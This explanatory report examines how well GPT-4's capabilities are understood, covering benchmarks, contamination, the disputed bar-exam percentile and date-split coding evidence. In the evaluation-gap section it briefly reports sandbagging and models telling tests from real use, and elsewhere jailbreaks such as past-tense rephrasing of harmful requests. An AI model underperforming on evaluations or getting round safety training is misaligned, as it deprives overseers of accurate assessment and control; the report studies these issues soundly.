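# How well the capabilities of GPT-4 and later multimodal models are understood, and why evaluation lags deployment

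## What GPT-4 is and what it means to understand a model's capabilities

GPT-4 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI announced on 14 March 2023. A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and can use this ability to answer questions, summarise documents or write code. GPT-4 is also multimodal, meaning that it accepts more than one kind of input, in this case text and images. It returns only text. At launch the public could use only text input, through the chat service ChatGPT and through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. OpenAI kept image input as a research preview and began preparing it for wider use with a single partner.

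OpenAI disclosed little about how it made GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a Transformer, a network design that weighs which parts of an input matter most for the next step, and says the training data included publicly available material, such as internet text, and licensed material. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the computing power used to train it, the make-up of the data and the details of the training method, citing competition and safety. Fortune (2023) quoted Ben Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic AI, who complained that the 98-page paper disclosed nothing about the training data. The report did include benchmark comparisons, safety findings and a frank list of weaknesses, and *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the model series, credits it with a lasting influence on how the industry reports its models. Outsiders could therefore learn much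 about how GPT-4 performed, but they had little information to help them explain its results.

GPT-4 is now a historical model. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of models due for retirement, gives 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for the launch version. The remaining versions, including the later GPT-4 Turbo, were scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the substitute. A November 2026 edition of the list no longer includes GPT-4 among the models awaiting shutdown, which fits the October date, and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol to users of the original GPT-5. Researchers who doubt a test result from March 2023 can no longer rerun the test on the same model through the ordinary API. Outsiders can still analyze the answers already on file, but otherwise they have learned most of what they will learn about the model.

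### From training to deployment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research by more than 100 experts, divides the making of a general-purpose model into stages. Developers collect data, pre-train the model, post-train it, build it into a product, release it and monitor it. Testing happens within these stages rather than in one of its own. Developers typically alternate between post-training and tests until the results satisfy them, and some of the monitoring after release is also testing.

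In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that the actual next token receives a higher probability. The usual measure of error is the loss, which for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Any ability the model has in law, chemistry or Python is a by-product of predicting text about them, so the developer has to find out afterwards what abilities it has. The *training cutoff* is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. GPT-4's was September 2021, so it generally had no information about the 2022 football World Cup.

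*Post-training* is the training that follows this general phase and turns a text predictor into an assistant. GPT-4's base model, which had only been pre-trained, might respond to a question with any text that could plausibly follow it in a document. OpenAI therefore used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This changed how the model tended to respond, but by OpenAI's account it did not improve exam performance and would have lowered it without active effort.

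A *capability* is what a model can do under stated conditions. For example, GPT-4 could write correct Python functions for 67% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of coding tasks, without worked examples in the prompt. A *propensity* is what a model tends to do in ordinary use. An early version of GPT-4 refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, and a later version listed places to buy them, though both presumably had the information. Post-training can also reduce a propensity while leaving the capability behind it more or less intact, and OpenAI acknowledged that "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's training, could still get GPT-4 to produce forbidden content.

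Most testing relies on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. MMLU, for example, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4 answered 86.4% of them correctly, compared with 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the top models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models score above 90% on MMLU, so it is at or near saturation.

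A score can be misleading well before a benchmark is saturated. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. OpenAI discovered that GPT-4's training data included parts of the BIG-bench benchmark, and left BIG-bench out of its results. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. A multiple-choice arithmetic test has low construct validity if a model can find the right answer by ruling out implausible options, without doing the arithmetic.

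Scores also depend on how a model is tested. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show its best performance, through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. Bengio and colleagues note that models became abruptly better at adding large numbers once researchers prompted them to work step by step. The *harness* is the software around a model in a test, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions. A harness that lets a model run the code it has written gives it a chance to correct its mistakes. For longer tasks, researchers also measure the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A time horizon means very little without that rate. In evidence from before December 2025, the best systems had a time horizon of just over two hours on software tasks at 50% success, but only 25 minutes at 80%.

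When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, which reports its tests of the model. GPT-4's system card discussed risks including disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity, and drew on adversarial testing by more than 50 specialists engaged by OpenAI. *Deployment* means putting a model into public use, unless internal use is specified. OpenAI deployed GPT-4 internally for support, sales and programming before deploying it to ChatGPT subscribers. On launch day, the company also gave away Evals, its software for running benchmarks, so that anyone could report shortcomings, which shows that it did not regard the testing as finished.

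### Three senses of "well understood"

People can mean different things when they call a model's capabilities well or poorly understood, and much disagreement about GPT-4 comes from confusing these meanings.

One way to understand a model's capabilities is to forecast them. Before training begins, the developer predicts the finished model's scores, which can later be compared with the actual results. OpenAI invested heavily in this for GPT-4 and predicted some of its results from much smaller models, but acknowledged that certain capabilities remained hard to predict. Such forecasts are valuable because developers have to make some decisions, such as which safeguards to prepare, before there is a model to test.

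Another kind of understanding is the tester's account of the finished model: which kinds of task it can do, under which conditions and how often, and which it cannot do. Showing what a model cannot do is much harder than showing what it can. A single success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the tester chose a poor prompt. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a given task, which is a problem because some of the tasks are dangerous.

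Users also need to judge whether the model will succeed on the task at hand. Average accuracy is of limited help, because someone who knows that a model gets four in five answers right still can't tell whether a particular answer is wrong. A reliable probability for each answer would help more. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on a portion of MMLU, meaning that among the answers to which it gave a probability of, say, 70%, about 70% were correct. OpenAI found that post-training, which made GPT-4 usable as an assistant, made this calibration significantly worse, so the probabilities became a less reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones.

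Someone can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. A developer can forecast a model's average score to within a point without knowing which questions it will miss. A tester can measure the error rate on tax questions precisely, but that rate hardly helps a person decide whether to trust the answer to a single tax question. Conversely, a programmer who has used a model every day for a year may judge very well when to trust it with a certain kind of bug, yet have no theory of its capabilities. Each kind of understanding therefore requires different evidence. Forecasts require predictions recorded before the results are known, a tester's account requires varied tasks under varied conditions, and claims about users require observation of people deciding when to rely on the model.

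### Why a general-purpose model is hard to test

GPT-4 is a general-purpose model, one that performs many kinds of task across many settings. Its users keep inventing new tasks, so nobody can list everything it should handle, as a tester can list the weights a kitchen scale should handle before trying a spread of them and certifying the scale. Every test of GPT-4 covers only a sample of its uses, and evaluators must generalise from that sample to uses they did not test.

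Most testing relies on sampling, which works well when the tester can draw at random from all the cases that matter. Benchmarks do not meet that condition. If we treat MMLU's 14,000 questions as a random sample of questions of their kind, GPT-4's score of 86.4% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points either way. That margin applies only to more questions of the same kind. Inferring from the score whether GPT-4 can draft a lease or find the fault in a spreadsheet is a judgement, and adding more MMLU questions would not make it more reliable.

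It is often reasonable to infer one human ability from another, because human abilities tend to occur together. Anyone who can solve graduate physics problems can also count the chairs in a photograph. AI models' abilities are less predictable. Bengio and colleagues call them "jagged" because leading systems do well on some very difficult tasks but fail at others that look simple, such as counting objects in an image. Irrelevant details in a mathematics problem can lower a model's accuracy considerably. In one study they cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Researchers also got past some models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Testers therefore have to vary wording, language and setting as well as the task. Fifty tasks in twenty phrasings and ten languages require 10,000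 trials, even without tools or long conversations.

Evaluation is easier for a company that uses a model for one purpose, because it can collect its own cases and test the model on a sample of them. According to OpenAI, the payments company Stripe did something close to this when it measured the accuracy of a documentation tool built on OpenAI's models. The developer cannot limit its evaluation to one purpose, because it releases the same model to everybody at once.

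### OpenAI's claim and the evaluation gap

OpenAI's claim for GPT-4 was large but more careful than its reputation. It was about exam performance, and the company acknowledged that exams leave a good deal open. OpenAI reported "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks", with a simulated bar exam as the leading example, and in the same sentence called the model less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios. It also warned that GPT-4 "hallucinates", meaning it states invented facts as if they were true, and makes simple reasoning errors that seem at odds with its competence elsewhere. The model could accept obviously false statements from a user and introduce security flaws into code. For high-stakes work, OpenAI recommended safeguards such as human review, or avoiding such uses altogether.

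Bengio and colleagues find that current methods do not reliably assess what models can do or how they tend to behave. They use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. They object to what people infer from high exam scores, but do not dispute the scores themselves.

They trace the gap partly to the tests, many of which do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, often because models can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions. Strong results also fail to carry over to actual use. In a medical study that they cite, models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers during more than 300,000 real interactions. In another, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as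 endorsing false beliefs, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. The second result is perhaps more troubling, because a developer who checked only the benchmarks would have missed the problem.

Most of this evidence suggests that tests overstate what the models can do, but tests can also understate it. Experiments have produced "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in an evaluation than elsewhere, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Weak elicitation can also lower scores. A low score is therefore no more trustworthy than a high one. Bengio and colleagues survey work published before December 2025, so their finding does not rest on tests of 2026 models.

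The remaining reason for the gap is that people use models for more kinds of tasks than testers can anticipate, so some failures appear only after release. Better benchmarks or a longer wait before launch might narrow the gap but would not close it. OpenAI allowed for this in 2023, when it wrote that its safety training had to be combined with monitoring after release.

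## GPT-4's bar exam score and its other exam results

OpenAI's best-known evidence of GPT-4's capabilities was a score of 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers used in many American states. OpenAI put this at around the 90th percentile and GPT-3.5's score of 213 at around the 10th. Later work has largely upheld the score of 298, but the percentile depended on an unusually weak comparison group. A law firm could infer little from either number about how GPT-4 would handle a client's problem.

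### How OpenAI ran the exams

The bar exam was one of about thirty exams in the technical report. The others ranged from university entrance tests to theory papers for sommeliers. OpenAI used recent official papers where these were public and otherwise bought practice papers from study guides. It did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams.

For multiple-choice sections, the prompt began with questions from a similar exam, each followed by a good explanation and the correct answer. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation for the new question and chose a letter. Tuning a prompt on an exam can inflate the score on that exam, so OpenAI obtained two versions of most of these exams, adjusted its method on one, and ran the other once for the score.

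For free-response questions, OpenAI gave GPT-4 a plain instruction and one attempt. Where writing quality counted, the prompt also included a high-scoring essay from the GRE, the American graduate-school admission test, to keep GPT-4 from answering too briefly. One or two contractors experienced in grading such essays marked these answers. OpenAI marked the rest on technical content, following the official guidelines.

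OpenAI calculated each overall score by combining the scores for the exam's parts, using published formulas or the closest approximation it could find, and then looked up the percentile in a table of human results. For Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American school pupils take for university credit, the percentile is a range because grades only run from 1 to 5 and many pupils share each one. The scores below are for the version of GPT-4 that could process the images in a question.

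| Exam | GPT-4 | Percentile | GPT-3.5 | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298/400 | about 90th | 213/400 | about 10th |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 | about 88th | 149 | about 40th |
| AP Biology | 5/5 | 85th–100th | 4/5 | 62nd–85th |
| GRE Writing | 4/6 | about 54th | 4/6 | about 54th |
| AP English Literature | 2/5 | 8th–22nd | 2/5 | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30/150 | 6th–12th | 36/150 | 10th–19th |
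| Codeforces (programming contests) | rating 392 | below 5th | rating 260 | below 5th |

Few people would get GPT-4's mix of exam results. It scored lower than GPT-3.5 on the AMC 10 but doubled GPT-3.5's score on the AMC 12, the version for older students. Each contest has only 25 questions, so some of that difference is probably noise. Chance is less likely to explain the Codeforces result. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on ten recent contests with ten attempts at each problem, and it solved no problems in about half of the simulated contests.

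GPT-4 scored no higher than GPT-3.5 on AP English Literature, AP English Language or GRE Writing. This is also puzzling, because GPT-4 gained 85 points on the bar exam, and written answers make up half of that exam.

### The contamination check

Most of the exam papers were public, so GPT-4's training data might have included the questions. To check, OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training data, picked three random 50-character strings from each question, and searched the training data for them. It counted a question as contaminated if any of the three matched. OpenAI then calculated a second score without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two.

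This method will find a word-for-word copy of a question. It can easily miss a copy with different names and sums of money, and it will miss a thorough paraphrase or a translation. It can also raise false alarms because it ignores the answers, so a match may mean only that GPT-4 had seen a reading passage, not the question's solution. OpenAI acknowledged both kinds of error. It did not check the post-training data, which it thought too small to matter.

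In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor called the method "superficial and sloppy". They would have preferred one that measures how similar two texts are in content, though they admit there is no objective threshold for too much similarity. Their best evidence that GPT-4 memorised some of its training problems is that its success on programming problems depended on the problems' dates, which the next section examines.

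The share of contaminated questions ranged from none on the bar exam and Codeforces to all on GRE Writing. The oddest result was on the LSAT, where GPT-4 did worse on the questions flagged as contaminated, the opposite of what memorisation should have produced. The check flagged 39 of the 100 questions, and GPT-4 answered 25 of those correctly (64%), compared with 51 of the other 61 (84%). Without the flagged questions, its LSAT score would have risen from 163 to 169, or from about the 88th percentile to the 97th. The flagged questions may have been harder, or GPT-4 may have seen their text without their answers.

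On the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, GPT-4 did better on the flagged questions, as expected, getting 76% correct compared with 60% on the other questions, but there were only ten of those. OpenAI concluded from the whole set that the differences were generally small and went in both directions, so contamination had not distorted the results much. That conclusion is fair for exact copies but weaker for near-copies, because any that the check missed are counted among the supposedly clean questions and raise the score there too.

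The bar exam is less exposed to this doubt than many of the others. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), who ran the test, report in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* that the written questions came from the July 2022 exam, and GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021. The multiple-choice questions were official questions from past exams, which the examiners sell as a practice paper. AI Snake Oil had inferred that the whole exam was new, but this was true only of the written questions. However, OpenAI's check found no match in the training data for any of the exam's questions.

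### From the 90th percentile to the 62nd

The Uniform Bar Exam takes two days. Half of the 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half come from six essays and two "performance tests", in which the candidate drafts a document such as a legal memo from supplied materials. A score of 270 is enough to pass in nearly all the states that use the exam.

Both OpenAI and the team that ran the exam had an interest in the result. Two of the team's four members, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, were legal scholars, and the other two worked for the legal software company Casetext. LawNext's *GPT takes the bar exam again* (2023) reported that Casetext had just launched a legal assistant that ran on GPT-4. The team's paper came out on 14 March 2023 as part of the GPT-4 launch, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning*. These interests don't make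 the score wrong, but they were a good reason for an outside check.

Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, re-evaluated GPT-4's bar exam performance in a draft posted in May 2023. The final version is *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024). He first looked for the source of the 90th percentile figure. OpenAI's report cites no source for this exam, and no official one exists because the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles. The most likely source is a footnote in an early draft by Katz's team, which mentions a percentile chart from a recent exam. The best-known charts of this kind come from Illinois, which published them for its own, similar exam until 2019. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

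Many people who fail the bar exam in July retake it in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeat takers. Repeat takers score much lower than first-time takers, so a given score ranks higher in February than in July. On the Illinois charts, the median score was equivalent to about 264 in February and about 282 in July. On the latest July chart that Martínez could find, GPT-4's score of 298 falls to about the 68th percentile.

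Even July includes some repeat takers, roughly 23% nationally, so Martínez also estimated a percentile among first-timers. He assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which requires only a mean and a standard deviation. First-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the written half to match it, so the mean for the whole exam is about 2 × 143.8 = 287.6. For the standard deviation he used New York, the state with the most candidates. If *x* is the pass mark, *μ* the mean and *z* the number of standard deviations from the mean that corresponds to the share of candidates who fail, then the standard deviation is

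σ = (*x* − *μ*) / *z*

A standard deviation of about 34 reproduces his results. GPT-4's score of 298 is then (298 − 287.6) / 34 ≈ 0.31 standard deviations above the mean, which is the 62nd percentile of a normal distribution.

To compare GPT-4 with people who became eligible to practise, Martínez excluded everyone who scored below 270. That score is 0.52 standard deviations below the mean, and about 30.2% of first-timers fall short of it, leaving 69.8% who passed. GPT-4 outscored 62.0% of all first-timers, so those who passed with a lower score than GPT-4 make up 62.0 − 30.2 = 31.8% of first-timers. GPT-4 therefore did better than 31.8 / 69.8, or about 45.6%, of the people who passed. Martínez gives the 45th percentile in his results section but the 48th in his abstract, which is the figure in his table for a score of 300.

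| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers (Illinois) | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July takers (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The estimates for the last two groups rest on assumptions, but moderate errors in these would not make the original claim correct. With a standard deviation of 30 instead of 34, GPT-4 would be at the 64th percentile among first-timers, and with 40 it would be at the 60th. The 15th percentile estimate for written answers is less reliable because Martínez assumed that everyone who scored below 135 on the written half failed the whole exam, although a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays. He concedes that this assumption is implausible.

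The right comparison group depends on the question. Martínez, quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, favours first-time takers, or those who passed if the point is to compare GPT-4 with a lawyer. A reader who sees the phrase "top 10% of test takers" is unlikely to imagine a group in which most people have already failed once. Against first-time takers or the July candidates, the more natural comparisons, GPT-4 was above average but well short of the top 10%.

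### Replication and the grading of the essays

All of these percentiles assume that the score of 298 is correct. Martínez also checked the multiple-choice part of that score by running GPT-4 on the official questions 50 times, with the original team's two prompts and five settings for the randomness of the output. GPT-4 averaged 75.6% correct, almost exactly the team's reported 75.7%, which is more direct confirmation than most claims from GPT-4's launch have had.

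He then changed the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the questions right when simply asked to answer them, and 79.5% when given detailed instructions and several worked examples. These scores correspond to about the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time takers. Because changing the prompt alone can move the model's rank by more than 20 percentile points, a claim about its rank needs to include the prompt.

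Martínez could not confirm the written score in the same way, and he doubted the grading. Official graders use a detailed scoring guide for each question, receive training, and practise on a common set of essays until their marks agree. In the original study, team members compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" published by the state of Maryland. The marks those answers received are not publicly known. The team's graders were lawyers but reported no training in bar exam grading, and at first they knew whose work they were marking. GPT-4's lack of progress on other writing exams also made Martínez suspicious. He calculated that if the true written score were 9 points lower, GPT-4 would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time test-takers on the written half.

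Katz and colleagues also gave GPT-4 some help that human candidates do not get. They presented the parts of every essay question one at a time because they found that GPT-4 then wrote fuller answers. Candidates have to divide up the question and their time themselves.

According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, Katz and Bommarito stood by their conclusions, including the 90th percentile, and promised that the final paper would clear up some misunderstandings. That paper was published in April 2024, and its main text reports points instead of an overall percentile. It gives GPT-4 a total of 297: 157 for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the performance tests. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official grading process. They say that they debated each mark and graded conservatively, and that colleagues who looked at samples gave the same marks or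 higher. They also published all of GPT-4's answers so that readers could judge them.

Their defence adequately supports the claim in their title. GPT-4 could have lost 27 points on the written half and still passed in most states, and Martínez agrees that only wildly inaccurate marks would overturn the pass. But the defence is too weak to support a percentile, which can change considerably with a few points. The published answers also contain substantial mistakes, though many successful candidates make similar ones. For example, GPT-4 miscalculated how to distribute the assets of an invalid trust and misapplied the rule against perpetuities, a notoriously difficult part of property law.

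### Whether a human exam is a valid test of a model

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to drawing conclusions about legal work from GPT-4's bar exam score even if the model had beaten 90% of first-time candidates on questions it had certainly never seen. They regard such inferences as a deeper problem than contamination.

An exam tests a small part of what a professional does and relies on the fact that people who have the tested abilities tend to have the others too. A language model may arrive at the right answers differently from a person. It has probably trained on questions similar to almost any exam question, even if not on the question itself, and can therefore answer with shallower reasoning. It lacks such examples when a client asks about a new technology or last week's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor credit Emily Bender with the point that tests designed for humans lack construct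 validity for models. They add that bar exams overemphasise subject knowledge at the expense of practical skill, and knowledge is what language models are best at.

The bar exam is also an imperfect measure of human candidates' legal ability. Martínez points out that the Uniform Bar Exam tests general principles instead of any particular state's law, and that legal work does not consist of answering multiple-choice questions. Candidates also have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, so even a genuine 90th-percentile score would have meant less than it does on the LSAT, where a higher score helps with law school admission. GPT-4 also had an advantage over human candidates, who sit the exam without books, because it had learned so much of the relevant text in training.

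The general advantages of a machine do not explain GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, which had also absorbed a vast amount of text and took the same exam. In the Katz study, GPT-4 got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 49.2% for ChatGPT, which ran on a GPT-3.5 model, and an average of about 68% for human candidates. Martínez, who did most to lower estimates of GPT-4's percentile, still calls the improvement impressive. He estimates that GPT-3.5 scored in the 2nd percentile among first-time test takers and GPT-4 in the 62nd.

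Exams also test knowledge that people need at work. A lawyer has to know when a court will admit an expert's testimony to advise on it, and GPT-4's essay set out all four requirements of the federal rule, while ChatGPT's missed one. The performance tests measure more than recall, because they are set in an invented jurisdiction and supply all the law that the candidate needs. Katz and colleagues expected this to confuse a model that had learned the real law. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6, the same as on the essays, though both scores come from the same disputed grading. It also correctly worked out that a court could annul a couple's marriage but had no power over their property in another state, an answer it could not have reached by recall alone.

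Narayanan and Kapoor cite an example by Melanie Mitchell as evidence of shallow reasoning. ChatGPT failed a business-school question after small changes that would not fool a person. A reader who tried the question on GPT-4 commented that it answered correctly every time. The trial was brief and informal, but it suggests that one model's failure may not carry over to the next model.

The reply shows that GPT-4 knew more law than GPT-3.5 and could apply it better to exam questions. The objection to the larger inference still holds, because an exam score does not measure how often GPT-4 would get real legal work right. To find that out, Narayanan and Kapoor recommended testing models on the tasks that professionals actually do and studying professionals who use the models. Researchers have since done both. The rest of this section covers legal tasks. The trials with people are covered later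 in this report, including one that compared models' medical knowledge with the public's use of them.

### Tests of models on legal work in 2025 and 2026

The recent tests did not include GPT-4, so they cannot establish what it could have done for a lawyer in 2023, but they give some indication of how much legal work its much stronger successors can complete.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 research questions about American law. Practising attorneys wrote the questions around new sets of facts and spent about four hours on each. The models had up to three hours and could search the web and a database of court decisions. Each question had, on average, nine criteria that the attorneys considered necessary for a correct answer. An answer passed only if it met every criterion and its citations were genuine.

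Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the American company Anthropic, had the highest pass rate, at 42.9% of the questions. With partial credit for each criterion, it scored 85.4%. GPT-5.5 passed on 40.0% of the questions, and the weakest model on 12.6%.

Part of that difference is arithmetic, since a model that met each of nine criteria with a probability of 85%, independently of the others, would meet all nine only 23% of the time. But the faults were often serious. Across all the models, answers to 29.5% of the questions missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria, which include the central legal conclusion. In another 4.3% of cases, the answer met every criterion but contained a bad citation.

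Performance also varied between areas of law. The models' average pass rate was 44.2% in health law and 14.9% in family law, and it was lower when a question required reconciling several authorities. A bar exam reports one total for all its subjects, so a client with a custody dispute would learn little from it about how well a model handles family law.

Drozdov and colleagues also tested the models without tools, which is how GPT-4 took the bar exam. Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell to 8.7%, while its partial credit fell only to 63.0%. Working from memory, the model could still produce a good part of most answers but hardly ever a complete one. This helps explain how a model can do well on an exam and poorly at research, because bar examiners give marks for partial answers. GPT-4 passed with about three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions right and an average of 4.2 out of 6 on its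 essays.

The grading in this benchmark has had more scrutiny than the grading of GPT-4's bar essays. GPT-5.4 marked the answers, after a trial in which it agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87.4% of individual criteria; the comparable figure for the attorneys was 83.4%. The benchmark leaves out negotiation, strategy and advice to clients because these have no single correct answer. Each model answered each question only once, and all 13 models came out between February and June 2026, so the results do not cover later ones. The published scores compare models with a standard of correctness instead of with lawyers under the same time limit, and some lawyers would presumably miss criteria too.

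Drozdov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal AI tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. In China, *LexRubric* (2026) tested 18 models on 649 open-ended tasks drawn from legal consultations and the judicial exam, using more than 12,000 criteria written by experts. The tasks were difficult for current models, and the researchers warned against treating even a fairly high score as proof that a model is safe to use unsupervised in high-stakes legal decisions.

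Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to help meet the demand for affordable legal services, but they warned that it might still invent sources or misread facts, and they too recommended that a person remain involved for the foreseeable future. Human review would still have been needed in *Legal Research Bench*, where even the best model gave fully correct answers to fewer than half of the questions.

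## Programming problems from before and after GPT-4's training data ended

Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and keeps the dated problems online afterwards. In March 2023 the software engineer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the site's easiest problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If a problem's age made no difference, the chance that all ten successes would fall on the older problems would be 1 in 184,756.

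In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on problems from different points in 2021. It regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September but none from after 12 September, which matches its training cutoff. When they typed in a problem's title, GPT-4 added a link to the contest in which the problem had appeared, though the round number was off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so it must have memorised the link. This shows that the training data included material about the problems, though not necessarily their solutions.

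This objection does not apply to GPT-4's very low Codeforces rating, which came from recent contests. The finding is more worrying for the other tests, because nobody could sort their questions by date.

### The cutoff as a natural experiment

The direct way to measure contamination is to search the training data for each question and compare the model's results on questions that appear there with its results on those that don't. Outsiders could not do this because OpenAI withheld the data. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) instead treats the cutoff as a natural experiment, an event that sorts cases into groups much as a researcher would. Contest writers in 2021 did not know when OpenAI would stop collecting data, so a problem from August should resemble one from October, except that the August problem and its solutions were far more likely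 to be in GPT-4's training data.

The comparison is unfair if the newer problems also differ in other ways, such as being harder or covering different topics. But such differences usually emerge gradually, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that performance dropped within about a week. OpenAI also acknowledged that GPT-4 saw a small amount of later data, but this would make the drop smaller. The weakness of the early tests was their sample size. Horace He used twenty problems, and Narayanan and Kapoor didn't report how many they used.

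Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*. They gave 4,957 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 to GPT-4 and submitted its programs to the website's automatic judge. Because newer problems might be harder, they grouped the problems by Codeforces' difficulty rating, which depends on how contestants of known strength did during the contest.

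| Difficulty | Problems | Solved, up to September 2021 | Solved, from October 2021 | Solved at least once in five tries, up to September 2021 | Solved at least once in five tries, from October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (800–1100) | 1,683 | 81.4% | 11.7% | 94.0% | 20.1% |
| Medium (1200–1600) | 1,821 | 43.7% | 0% | 69.0% | 3.1% |
| Hard (1700–2400) | 1,453 | 11.4% | 0% | 21.2% | 0.9% |

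The drop appears in every group, so a shift towards harder problems cannot explain it. The ratings may drift as the contestants change, but one autumn's drift could hardly lower the success rate from 81% to 12%. The table also shows that GPT-4 could solve some new problems. A model that solves 11.7% of easy problems would fail ten in a row about 29% of the time, so it is not surprising that GPT-4 solved none of the ten in He's test.

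Simple recall does not fully explain the results on older problems either. GPT-4 solved 81% of the easy ones and only 11% of the hard ones, although solutions to both were online. Easy problems have shorter solutions and probably more copies on the web, which would make them easier to memorise. GPT-4 may also have remembered part of a solution and had to work out the rest, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggested.

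Huang and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with DeepSeek-Coder, a smaller Chinese model built for programming. On easy problems from January 2020 to September 2021, GPT-4's success rate was 73.2% and DeepSeek-Coder's was 22.7%. On later easy problems, the rates were 11.5% and 12.5%. This doesn't prove that GPT-4's whole lead came from memorization. A fair comparison needs problems that are new to both models, and DeepSeek-Coder, the newer model, had probably seen some of the later ones. Its success rate fell from 32.7% to 9.0% on problems published after March 2023.

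### Popular problems and rolling dates

If GPT-4 was remembering solutions, it should have done better on problems that appeared more often online, but only if they were published before the cutoff. Roberts and colleagues tested this prediction with the launch version of GPT-4 and about 8,100 Codeforces problems. They counted mentions of each problem in public projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and estimated how this count affected the odds that GPT-4's program would pass a test, after adjusting for the problem's difficulty.

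Before the cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count multiplied the odds of passing by 1.045. After the cutoff, the multiplier was 1.000, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.986 to 1.014. The earlier effect is small, enough to raise a 50% chance of passing to about 51%. Its disappearance is better evidence than its size, because if popular problems were easier for everyone, GPT-4 should have kept doing better on them after September 2021.

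Roberts and colleagues repeated the analysis on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that people normally solve by writing a program. They asked GPT-4 for only the final answer. The multiplier before the cutoff was 1.478, which would raise a 50% chance of success to about 60%. Recall is a natural explanation for correct answers to puzzles that usually need a program. GPT-4 solved none of the roughly 70 later puzzles, so the data cannot show whether popularity stopped mattering after the cutoff.

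Some results from Roberts and colleagues fit the memory explanation less well. GPT-4 was no better at recalling the titles of problems mentioned often on GitHub than those mentioned less often. For problems published after the cutoff, difficulty still predicted GPT-4's results, as it does for human programmers, which suggests some real programming skill. Roberts and colleagues accept that an unmeasured factor could have influenced both the problems and GPT-4's scores.

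*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) made splitting problems by date a routine method. It collected 612 problems published between May 2023 and August 2024 on the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Each problem carries its contest date, so a tester can score a new model only on problems published after the model's training data ended. The researchers add problems as new contests take place.

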